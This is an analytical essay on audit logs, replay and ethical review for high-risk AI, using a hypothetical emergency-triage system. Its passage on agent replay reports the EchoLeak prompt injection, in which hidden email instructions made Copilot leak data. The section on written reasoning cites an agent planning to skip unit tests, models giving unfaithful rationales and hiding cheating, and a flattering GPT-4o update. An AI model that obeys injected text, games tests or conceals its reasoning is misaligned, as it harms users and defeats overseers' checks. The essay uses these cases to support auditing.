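*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the developer's monitoring after sale, or to the operator's monitoring. This requirement is narrower than Kostenko's "all actions", and it leaves the developer to decide which events are relevant. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

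The exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. There is no similar list for triage.

The developer and the operator must each keep the logs they control. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, sets out the developer's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the triage software runs on the company's servers, the company probably controls the log, and the hospital might have nothing to show an auditor unless its contract entitles it to a copy.

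Six months is short compared with the audit intervals. An external auditor who came once a year would find only the most recent half of that year's logs, and one who came every two years, as article 13.2 of the model law allows, would find only a quarter of the logs since the last audit. A patient who took a year to find a lawyer would find no logs of their treatment. One can argue that a period suited to emergency medicine must be longer than the minimum, and I suspect most hospital lawyers would advise keeping logs longer. But the Act doesn't say how much longer, and an operator with something to hide will keep them for only six months.

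These duties are among those that the EU postponed, and many systems already in use will be exempt for longer. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and operators of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a private clinic installed the triage system in 2026 and the system's design never changed significantly, the clinic might never come under the EU logging rules.

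### Logging standards are still drafts

Technical standards should eventually supply the missing detail. The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, which the European standards bodies circulated in draft as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). It separates required from recommended information and groups the events that should trigger a log entry. Some events come from operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and user requests with their outcomes. Others come from human oversight or from automated monitoring, which might detect bias or gradual drift in the model's behaviour.

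Ordinary requests and outcomes must trigger log entries too. On the night of the missed heart attack, the software did not crash, the input was not unusual and no alarm went off, so a log that recorded only anomalies would have contained nothing about the woman.

The draft's introduction also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), addresses this with a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, and also includes clauses on retention, log protection and privacy. A statute could do the same by setting a minimum list of fields and letting operators add to it. Any decision to stop logging something should itself go into the log.

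Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that, of the two drafts, the international text supplies the technical foundation, while the European text connects it to the AI Act and can carry the presumption of conformity. On 5 June 2026, the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. The catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, which would leave developers less than six months before the first high-risk rules apply in December.

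### The case against keeping everything

The woman's entry contains her age, her symptoms and the minute she was ranked. The full log contains the same details for people who arrived after an overdose or a beating at home. It also records how quickly each nurse worked and how often they overruled the system, which an employer could use for purposes unrelated to patient safety.

Data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs, therefore conflicts with article 18.4, but Kostenko endorses both. Article 30.2 limits court systems to necessary data and calls for clear retention periods and deletion procedures. Article 19.7 lets anyone find out what data an AI system has collected about them and how they can view, edit or delete it. It makes no exception for logs, even though a hash chain exposes any edit to an old entry.

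The problem is more serious for children. Article 3.1(66) defines a mode of use with "minimal short-term logs" that cannot be used to identify the child. If the hospital had to offer that mode to a six-year-old with a fever, it would have less evidence about children, who are among its most vulnerable patients, than about other patients.

Article 2.5 gives the model law priority over general data protection legislation, so the logging duties would prevail over a deletion right in another statute. It doesn't resolve a conflict with article 19.7, which is part of the same law and relies on national legislation for its time limits. In the EU, by contrast, data protection law takes priority over the six-month minimum for keeping logs. But the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the law requires an organisation to keep and data needed in legal claims, so a patient could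 not normally use it to remove evidence from a log during the compulsory period.

Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for triage. If the hospital sees 60,000 emergency patients a year and writes 20 entries of 4 kilobytes for each, the log grows by 4.8 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But a single video camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day, or almost 20 terabytes a year, so a duty to keep every input for the whole life of a camera system would be very expensive. Logging can also slow a system down, according to the ISO/IEC draft. In an emergency department, that matters more than the cost of storage.

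The strongest objection to keeping logs for a long time is that they can leak, and nobody can take back a stolen medical record. Each extra year of logs adds to what a thief can steal at once. A hospital that keeps everything for ten years in case an auditor needs it accepts a definite risk to all its patients in return for evidence about a few of them.

### Pseudonyms, separate keys and shorter lives for sensitive data

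Better design can reduce the conflict considerably. The sample entry identifies the woman as P-7F3K, and a separate department should hold the list linking this code to her name. An auditor can then study thousands of rankings without knowing whose they are, and ask for a name only when necessary, such as to check a later diagnosis. Pseudonyms don't make the data anonymous, because staff could probably recognise a 97-year-old who arrived at 01:42 after falling off a horse, and a nurse's free-text note may contain a relative's name.

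Article 18.4 mentions hashing in connection with protecting personal data, but hashing alone protects an eight-digit patient number poorly. Such a number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for the match. The hospital should instead use random codes or a hash that also depends on a secret key.

Giving each patient a separate encryption key lets the hospital erase data without breaking the chain. The software encrypts the sensitive part of each patient's entries with that patient's key and computes the seals from the encrypted text. When the hospital has to erase the data, it destroys the key. The sensitive part becomes unreadable, but the encrypted text stays in place, so every seal still matches. This works only if the hospital destroys all backup copies of the key and nobody later breaks the encryption. To correct an entry, the hospital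 adds a new one that refers to it and leaves the original unchanged.

The hospital can also keep different parts of the log for different periods. One possible schedule would be:

| Part of the log | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full entries, with symptoms and notes | Two years | Covers at least one external audit and most complaints |
| Reduced entries: version, score, rank, overrides, age band, sex | Life of the system, and at least five years from treatment | Shows long-term patterns with less personal detail |
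| Configuration changes and seals | Ten years after the system's retirement | Contains little or no patient data |
| Everything from a night under investigation | Until the case ends | Preserves the evidence, including the rest of the queue |

This schedule arguably satisfies article 12.2, which requires decision logs for the whole life cycle but doesn't mention symptoms or notes. Article 19.2 does require the data used, but sets no period for keeping it. A legislature would have to adjust the two-year period to its own deadlines for medical claims.

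The last row depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. If the hospital discovered in the fourth year that women with chest pain had been waiting too long, the reduced entries would still show the longer waits and lower scores. But the nurses' notes from the first two years would be gone, so an auditor could not find out that the word "anxious" had been lowering the scores. A hospital could keep the full entries of a small random sample of patients for longer, under stricter access rules, so that an auditor could examine them if a fault came to light late.

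## Can an auditor reconstruct what the system did, and why?

An auditor with a trustworthy log can try to do three things. The first is to establish what happened, in this case that the triage system ranked a 61-year-old woman ninth of eleven at 01:42 on 14 March. The second is to reproduce the result by replay, which means running the same version of the system on the recorded inputs and settings to see whether it ranks the woman ninth again. The third is to find the cause, which might be the model, a fixed rule, what the nurse typed or an understaffed night shift.

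Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a perfect record of the ranking doesn't explain why the system produced it, and a system that returns ninth place in a thousand runs may be wrong in all of them.

The model law blurs the distinction between what a system did and why. Article 19.2 requires a log that permits "retrospective analysis", but in article 19.5 Kostenko wants a trail that establishes "cause-and-effect relationships" between the inputs, the algorithm's interpretation of them, the intermediate calculations and the result. A log can do this for a fixed rule because anyone can read the rule. An example is the rule that moved the woman from fourth place to ninth because her blood pressure reading was missing.

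For her urgency score, the log records only that the model produced 0.57 from these inputs. One input caused the low score if the score would have been higher without it, and no log contains scores for inputs the model never received. To test this, the auditor has to run the system again with that input changed. A log therefore can't satisfy article 19.5 without a working copy of the system. A legislature could instead require records complete enough to rerun any decision with different inputs.

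### From the complaint to a finding

The family's complaint includes the patient's name and a rough time. The department that holds the list of codes identifies her as P-7F3K, and the auditor collects every entry with that code, along with the queue at 01:42. The auditor checks the seals against those stored outside the hospital, then compares the recorded input with the admission form and asks the patient what she told the nurse. If the patient mentioned an aching jaw and the nurse typed only "chest discomfort, anxious", part of the error happened before the software did anything.

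Next, the auditor needs the system as it was that night. The company has probably released a newer version since, so it has to restore model 4.2 and rule set 11, with the same settings and supporting software. It does this on a separate machine because the auditor's test patients would join the real queue on the live system. She also checks that the restored model's fingerprint matches the one in the company's release records.

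She enters the recorded data for all eleven patients, because each patient's place depends on the others' data. If the replay gives 0.57, fourth place and then ninth, the restored system matches the log. If it doesn't, she has to find out why before going further. The company may have restored the wrong version, the log may lack an input, somebody may have altered the entry before its seal left the building, or the system may give different answers to the same input.

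After a successful replay, she can change one input at a time. Suppose she gets these results:

| Change to the recorded input | Score | Place by score | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | Fourth | Ninth |
| Normal blood pressure reading added | 0.57 | Fourth | Fourth |
| Sex changed to male | 0.63 | Third | Ninth |
| "Anxious" deleted | 0.71 | Second | Ninth |
| Reading added and "anxious" deleted | 0.71 | Second | Second |

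The patient's sex and the word "anxious" lowered her score, but an auditor who looked only at her final place in the queue would miss this, because the blood pressure rule sent her down the queue anyway. The auditor should therefore also test some changes together. If the company deleted only the blood pressure rule, the next anxious patient would still get too low a score.

The log also shows what the staff did with the ranking. Suppose it contains none of the required half-hourly reviews of the bottom of the queue between 01:42 and 04:40, when a doctor finally saw the woman. An auditor can't tell from the log why the reviews are missing, but the staff rota and an interview might reveal that the only nurse on duty spent most of that time resuscitating someone else.

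The auditor can now report that the rule moved the patient from fourth place to ninth, that the word "anxious" lowered her score from 0.71 to 0.57, and that nobody checked the bottom of the queue for three hours. Doctors saw the eight patients ahead of her at about one every 22 minutes. At that pace, she would have waited a little over an hour in fourth place and about 20 minutes in second. A cardiologist would have to judge whether the shorter wait would have prevented the damage to her heart.

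None of this explains why the model reacts to "anxious". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Some causes lie in how the developer trained and built the system, some in the circumstances of its use, and some in observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The missing blood pressure reading is one of the circumstances of use. The effect of "anxious" comes from the training data, so the auditor has to go back from the log to the dossier and the engineers.

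Even a system's engineers may not know why it behaved as it did. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records and full access to the model, yet according to Ezell and colleagues the cause was not obvious to the company. Its best explanation was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem.

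### Was she the only one?

One bad ranking could be an isolated error, so the auditor also reviews a random sample of past decisions. If a share p of all rankings is faulty, a ranking drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

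| Share of rankings that are faulty | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

If the auditor finds no fault in 300 rankings, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all rankings are faulty. With 60,000 emergency patients a year, that could still mean faulty rankings for almost 600 people.

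The formula also assumes that she recognises every fault in the sample. If she misses half of them, a fault rate of 1% is effectively 0.5%, and her chance with 300 cases falls to 78%. That could easily happen if she reads only the log entries, many of which will look reasonable until she compares them with the patient's later diagnosis. The sample must also be random, so the formula doesn't apply if the hospital picks the cases or leaves out those from night shifts.

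Random sampling is a poor way to find a fault that affects a small group. Suppose 1,200 of the 60,000 patients are women with vague chest symptoms, and the system misranks a fifth of them. Those 240 women are 0.4% of all patients. A random sample of 300 from the whole hospital would have only a 70% chance of including any of them, and the auditor might well dismiss a single case as bad luck. If she samples only women with vague chest symptoms, 14 cases give her a 96% chance of finding at least one error. She should therefore choose part of her sample based on the complaint, and draw the rest at random to look for faults that nobody has complained about.

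### When the same note gets a different answer

Replay should work well for the part of the triage system that turns numbers into a ranking. The language model that reads the nurse's notes is harder to replay, because it may give a different answer when it is run again on the same note.

Part of this variation is deliberate. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random from the likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output.

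Running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce the original output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs chosen at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

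The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. The order of the additions changes the total, and a language model performs an enormous number of additions. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests affects how it splits up the sums. So the model's reading of the woman's note could depend on how many other people were using the service at 01:42, which the hospital's log wouldn't record.

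Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant programs to add numbers in the same order however busy the server is. All 1,000 texts then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving software SGLang now offers repeatable output that builds on this work. A triage company could therefore make its system's output repeatable by using some extra computing time, which seems reasonable for a system that ranks emergency patients.

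An auditor trying to reproduce a system's answers would need the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can significantly change the answers. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, because a tiny rounding difference early on can change the reasoning that follows.

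If the software can give different scores for the same note, an auditor can run the woman's note 200 times. If all the scores fall between 0.56 and 0.58 and she comes fourth every time, the variation doesn't matter. If they range from 0.45 to 0.75, her place in the queue was partly luck, which is a serious finding about the system.

Repeated runs won't help if the original model version is gone. A company that rents its language model from a supplier may find after a year that the supplier has retired or changed it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric* that running a system again after such a change is a new experiment, not a reproduction. The triage company could avoid this by keeping its own copy of an open model, or by paying the supplier to preserve each version for as long as the hospital keeps the logs.

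### Playing back an agent's night

Replay is harder still for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as databases, browsers and email. Suppose the hospital adds an agent that reads patients' earlier records, orders blood tests and books beds, and one night it books a heart patient into the wrong ward. *Chronicle* (2026) lists several obstacles to reproducing such a failure. The model's answers vary, retries change how often a step runs, and the tools read information that has since changed. In this example, the list of free beds that the agent consulted no longer exists by morning.

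Some new tools get round this by recording every answer the agent received from the model and its other tools, then feeding the same answers back during replay. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design that stores each response under a hash of the exact request, so the software can look it up during replay instead of calling the model. In *Chronicle*, full replay of this kind reproduced six recorded failures identically, 20 times each.

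Strict replay is more like playing a recording than repeating an experiment, because it doesn't rerun the model. The auditor can step through everything the agent received and did, which is very useful, but she can't learn whether the model would make the same mistake again. *The Log is the Agent* calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", but that is true only for the software around the model.

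*Chronicle* also offers a compromise, in which new code runs at chosen steps and the recording supplies the rest. The hospital could keep the agent's recorded answers fixed, run a corrected booking step, and see whether it would have caught the wrong ward. But a change may lead the agent to make a request it didn't make that night. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of stored answers is then insufficient, so the test needs a rule for unmatched requests. The recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili wrote and describes stops with an error when a replay departs from the record. That is the right choice for an audit, since a made-up answer would make everything after it unreliable.

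By default, though, the same recorder lets the agent keep working when recording fails. A hospital would probably want this, because a broken logger shouldn't stop a blood test. But it means an auditor can't treat a missing log entry as proof that the agent did nothing.

Exact repetition may be the wrong goal for agents. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an organisation can trace how it reached a result without repeating the model's run if it keeps the starting information, the outside interactions, the check made before accepting the result, and the outcome. In the wrong-ward case, this would mean keeping the patient's record as the agent read it, the bed list at that minute, and whatever check let the booking through. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the inputs and outputs of every component, the versions and settings, and the state of each tool before,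 during and after its use.

The hospital can't rely on its supplier to keep these records. At the time of that paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default. If a complaint arrived after six weeks, the hospital's own log might be the only record left.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows why such records matter. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have distinguished the two and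 complied anyway. These faults would need different fixes, so outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's was adequate without the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning.

### A model's written reasons

Written reasoning looks like the explanation that article 19.5 calls for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats it as especially important because intentions often appear there before the agent acts on them. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote down its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers use to catch errors.

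But the reasons a model writes down are not always the real ones. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, cited by Ezell and colleagues, the correct answer to every multiple-choice example in the prompt was (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern. Training can make this worse. Another study that Ezell and colleagues cite found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

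An auditor should give more weight to an admission than to an innocent explanation. If a model writes that it will skip the tests and then skips them, the written plan is good evidence. If the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the auditor learns much less.

The auditor can also test the stated reason. Suppose the triage system's language model wrote "low urgency, pulse normal" about the woman. The auditor replays the note with a pulse of 130, and the score hardly changes. She then restores the original pulse and deletes "anxious", and the score jumps to 0.71. She has found that the stated reason was wrong without needing to understand the model's internals. The same test would suit the digital reports that article 19.6 requires for automated decisions with significant consequences. These reports must explain how each main factor influenced the result, but the article doesn't require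 anyone to check whether the explanation is correct.

### Results that nobody can reproduce in court

Kostenko takes replay most seriously in chapter 30, which covers AI tools that courts use. The chapter's opening text requires fixed versions, parameters and runtime (the software environment in which the model runs). If nobody can reproduce a result under the logged conditions, it loses weight as evidence or becomes inadmissible. Article 30.3 is stricter, because it makes the "reproducibility of a specific conclusion" a condition for considering the result at all. A judge who admitted a result that couldn't be reproduced, but gave it little weight, could rely on the opening text but would breach Article 30.3.

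The purpose is sound, because a defendant can hardly answer an accusation that changes with each run. For example, a program might search a defendant's messages and flag 40 as suspicious, then flag only 31 when the defence expert runs it again. Kostenko also rightly does not assume that repeatable results are correct, since article 30.3 separately requires proof that the model is valid for the task, the data are good enough and there is no prohibited bias.

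The logging rule in Article 30.2 undermines all this, because it demands "deterministic replay" but requires the log to contain only a "generalized description" of the input. An expert can't rerun the system from a description like "messages between the two suspects, March to May". The expert would need the exact files and wording of the request, which the court could keep under seal.

Chapter 30 also doesn't define what counts as reproducing a result. Most of the 1,000 answers about Feynman would fail if the text had to be identical, although "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct. If only the substance has to match, the parties will argue about what the substance is. The court could settle this before the replay by specifying which differences matter, such as a different set of flagged messages.

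The rule should not extend to the woman's lawsuit against the hospital, where ninth place is her evidence that something went wrong. If the company had deleted version 4.2, nobody could reproduce the ranking and a strict rule would exclude it, so the company would benefit from its own failure to keep the software. In such cases, it would be better to let the court draw conclusions against whoever should have kept that version.

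Chapter 30 bans "silent" updates while a case is running. The supplier may update the system only under an approved protocol, with notice to the court and the parties, and a system that is updated silently can lose its certificate. Triage patients have no equivalent protection, because the general rule only requires a report within 15 days of a change. The Chapter 30 ban doesn't cover announced updates, so a court could still install security fixes during a trial that lasts for years, and keep the old version for replay. The escrow clause helps preserve the old version, but it omits the runtime, which the expert would also need.

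The ban is hardest to enforce when the court rents a language model over the internet. The supplier can change the model on its own servers, and the court may notice only slightly different answers. A contract can forbid this, but someone would have to check compliance, perhaps by sending the same fifty questions every week and comparing the replies.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*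 (2026) describes how Maven used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets and help match weapons to them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the company didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he believed this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web points out that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether the principle was obeyed. The developer may have nothing to give an auditor, because the records of what Maven recommended and who approved it belong to the operator.

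The fullest account comes from unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Maven included it among the recommended targets, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

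If that account is right, a replay would probably produce the same recommendation, and the software would appear to be working normally. The auditor would learn more by correcting the label and running the software again. She would also want to know where the label came from, when somebody last checked it, and what the approving officer looked at and for how long. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once, so that average isn't how long each officer had per target, but a log of their actions could show the actual time.

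Nobody has published such a log. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. The Pentagon may already know from its records what Maven did, but the families in Minab have no way to find out.

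## How do ethical conclusions enter the review of high-risk systems?

An auditor who replays the night of the missed heart attack can discover that the word "anxious" lowered the woman's score, but the replay can't settle whether a hospital should use a system that makes some patients wait longer so that doctors can see most others sooner. Kostenko leaves that question to an ethical examination, and article 19.2 lets auditors read the examination's written result, called the ethical conclusion.

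Article 3.1 defines 73 terms, but not "ethical conclusion". The closest is "ethical assessment", a systematic analysis of a system's goals, means and consequences involving an independent expert council. Other chapters call for ethical examination, ethical expertise or ethical due diligence. These are probably different translations of the same Ukrainian phrase, *етична експертиза*. Treating them as one procedure makes sense because otherwise the hospital would need a separate panel for each name.

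### The people who write the conclusion

Under article 17.2, everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle must set up a permanent internal ethics commission. Its members should be independent ethicists, human rights defenders, sociologists, psychologists, engineers and representatives of users. The commission can start a review, suspend a project or take its concerns to the regulator. Article 26.2 lists more professions, from law and philosophy to ecology, and requires outside experts for high-risk systems.

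An internal commission can have independent members, just as hospitals' research ethics committees often include outsiders. But if the triage company appoints the members, pays them and can replace them, they have a reason to judge its product leniently. The outside experts only partly solve this, since the company would presumably choose them too.

Neither list includes a doctor. "Representatives of users" might include a nurse, but a commission could meet the requirements of both articles without anyone who has treated a heart attack. Such a commission could conclude that men and women with the same symptoms should wait equally long, but it couldn't judge how dangerous a three-hour wait is. The hospital would therefore be wise to add an emergency doctor and a former patient.

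The company and each of its forty hospitals would need a commission, so 41 commissions could examine the same product. They might well disagree, and article 17.2 has no rule about whose view prevails. In practice, the company's commission could hold back a new version from everyone, while a hospital's commission could only stop its own hospital from installing it.

### What the commission examines, and when

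Chapter 26 lists the risks that an ethical examination covers: manipulation of behaviour, intrusion into private life, disproportionate effects on particular groups, and damage to the balance between innovation and public trust. For the triage system, the effects on particular groups matter most. Article 16.5 also requires the assessors to work out how to reduce the risks they find.

Article 26.1 requires an examination before the system goes into use, further examinations during use, and a retrospective check of how the system has affected people's lives. It sets no intervals, so the hospital would have to take its dates from the audit clauses.

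The first examination would have to rely on the company's test results. Later ones could use the hospital's log to compare how long men and women waited. For the retrospective check, the commission could follow patients after discharge to see whether those who waited longest had more heart damage. This check takes the longest, but it's the only one that measures the harm itself.

### How the conclusion reaches the auditor and the certifier

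Article 26.2 lists four standard forms for the result: an ethical passport, a certificate of compliance, a digital register of ethical status, and a risk indicator modelled on a traffic light. It's unclear whether a system needs all four or only one. A traffic light alone would be nearly useless to an auditor, because she couldn't tell from a yellow light whether the commission was worried about women with chest pain or about the storage of patients' names. The chapter's opening text requires the result to identify risks, but not to give reasons or record disagreement among commission members.

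The same article makes the results public, so the auditor's right to read them under article 19.2 looks redundant. That right adds something only if "ethical conclusions" covers more than the published result, such as the commission's working papers. A legislature should name the working papers in article 19.2, because they would show whether the members saw the test results for women.

An auditor who has the papers can check the facts behind the conclusion without sharing the commission's values. Suppose the commission approved the system on condition that a nurse reviewed the bottom of the queue every half hour. If the log shows that nurses didn't do this, the approval no longer supports the way the hospital uses the system.

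At the next stage, certification, article 17.4 makes ethical responsibility a mandatory criterion for high-risk systems in healthcare, justice, education and public services. It doesn't mention the commission's conclusion, but article 26.2 makes the ethical passport and the other documents a criterion for certification. Under article 23.4, ethics councils and human rights organisations also sit on the certification commission. They have only an advisory vote, but they can file a separate opinion that the other members must consider.

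Certification also depends on a yearly ethics report, which article 17.5 requires from developers and operators. The report covers the system's effects on human rights, vulnerable groups, users' mental health and the environment. It also describes the work of the ethics commission, complaints, disputed decisions and the expected effects of planned changes. The complaints and disputed decisions would be most useful to an auditor, because she could compare them with the log.

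But the hospital writes this report about itself and has to include the results of an independent ethical audit only "if any" exist, so a report can comply without any outside opinion. A new triage system also has no users or complaints before its first certificate, so it can't meet the requirement literally, and the certifier would presumably accept a forecast instead.

The rules are stricter for courts. Under article 30.2, an authorised body must certify an AI tool before a court uses it. The ethics council and human rights experts take part in the certification, and the certificate lasts at most twelve months. The assessment covers the tool's effects on human rights, any discriminatory results, the means of stopping or overruling it, and its reliability and security. If the body revokes the certificate, for example because of a serious defect, every court must stop using the tool immediately.

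The general certificate for high-risk systems lasts twice as long. The longer term is hard to justify for triage, because a bad ranking can kill a patient within hours, while a defendant can usually appeal a bad judgment.

### Accurate overall, but too slow for women

A technical audit would compare the company's test results with a specification. If the purchase contract requires 95% accuracy, the triage system passes with 97%, even though it identified only 40% of the women and 73% of the men who needed urgent care.

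A good technical auditor would also report the gap between men and women. Article 20.2 requires developers and operators to compare errors across groups, including whether the system misses cases equally often in each. It sets no threshold, so the auditor couldn't say whether a gap of 33 percentage points is a failure. But she could report that, with only 20 women with urgent cases in the test, the true share of such women that the system finds could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19% and 64%.

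Suppose the company now offers to close the gap either by lowering the score at which the system marks a woman as urgent or by raising that score for men.

| Version | Urgent women found | Urgent men found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 10 | 97.0% |
| Lower score needed for women | 14 of 20 (70%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 26 | 96.0% |
| Higher score needed for men | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 4 | 96.6% |

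Raising the score for men makes the shares exactly equal and gives higher accuracy than lowering the score for women, so an audit of accuracy and equality alone would favor it. But it misses 30 of the 50 urgent patients, while lowering the score for women misses 14. An ethical examination should reject it at once, because it helps no woman and leaves ten more urgent men waiting.

Lowering the score for women is a harder case. The system finds six more urgent women, but it also moves 16 more non-urgent patients towards the front of the queue. Everyone behind them waits longer, including the urgent patients the system still misses. The commission would have to ask how long the extra delay is and who bears it. Most people would probably accept four more minutes each, but if the delay is forty minutes, the department may need another doctor more than a different score.

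The commission should also question the company's use of senior doctors' judgement as the standard for a correct ranking. If those doctors also tend to underrate women's chest pain, the system's rankings can match their judgement and still be unfair. A technical audit that accepted that judgement as correct would not detect the unfairness.

The technical report might state that version 4.2 meets the accuracy requirement, that it finds 40% of urgent cases among women and 73% among men, and that the test was too small to give a precise figure for women. The ethical conclusion might be that the hospital shouldn't use version 4.2 for patients with chest symptoms, but may use the version with the lower score for women if nurses check the queue every half hour. It might also note that one member disagreed because of the extra false alarms. The commission couldn't have reached that view without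 the technical figures, so the technical audit should come first.

### When a conclusion is mandatory, and whom it binds

Article 19.2 does not make clear whether every high-risk system needs an ethical conclusion, but Article 4.2 largely settles the question by making independent ethical expertise mandatory for all high-risk and generative models. Articles 5.1 and 15.3 support this reading because they require ethical audits of high-risk systems before launch and for certification.

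Other clauses are much broader. Article 16.5 requires a prior ethical assessment of every AI system in healthcare, so the hospital's appointment-booking chatbot would need one. Article 4.3 requires ethical due diligence for all AI systems, whatever their risk class, which, read literally, would include a spam filter.

Whether the conclusion binds the regulator is less clear. According to article 26.1, the examination is not "optional or consultative". That settles only that somebody must hold one, because a duty to obtain an opinion is different from a duty to follow it. The clauses on consequences vary:

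| Situation | Consequence | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Public-sector system with no impact assessment, or with unsatisfactory results | Sufficient grounds for a complete ban until the operator removes the risks | 20.3 |
| System with no assessment of its effects on human dignity | Grounds for ending its operation | 25.2 |
| High-risk system that violates ethical responsibility | The regulator may suspend it, order changes, impose penalties or ban further use | 17.4 |
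| Gross or systematic violation of ethical standards | Temporary withdrawal, based on the AI Ethics Council's conclusion | 16.4 |

On the whole, a missing ethical conclusion is a serious legal obstacle, while a negative one permits the regulator to act but doesn't require it to. A favourable conclusion doesn't oblige the certifier to approve the system, since it's one of several criteria.

Article 16.4 comes closest to giving an ethical conclusion binding force. It requires the temporary withdrawal of systems that spread propaganda, manipulate people without their knowledge, conceal human rights violations or violate the foundations of dignity, justice or equality. The decision rests on the Ethics Council's conclusion "in coordination with" the authority for digital policy. The article has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two, but if the Ethics Council is the advisory council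 of article 3.1, the authority presumably decides.

The order of events is also confusing, because the system's withdrawal and a public ethical investigation are supposed to start at the same time, but the withdrawal depends on a conclusion that the Council would normally reach after an investigation. The sensible solution is for the Council to issue a short preliminary conclusion, then a full one. For the triage system, the Council would have to decide quickly whether ranking women too low is a "systematic" violation of equality even though nobody intended it. It probably should count as one, because the harm to patients is the same either way.

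The company could appeal, but the rules for doing so are spread across several articles. Article 16.3 provides for appeals against the results of ethical certification, but only for systems used by the state, in defence or in critical infrastructure. Articles 14.6 and 19.8 provide for review of a regulator's decision to suspend or ban a system. A company whose commission wrote a damaging conclusion might therefore have to wait until the regulator acted on it before it could appeal. None of these articles sets a deadline or names a body to hear the appeal.

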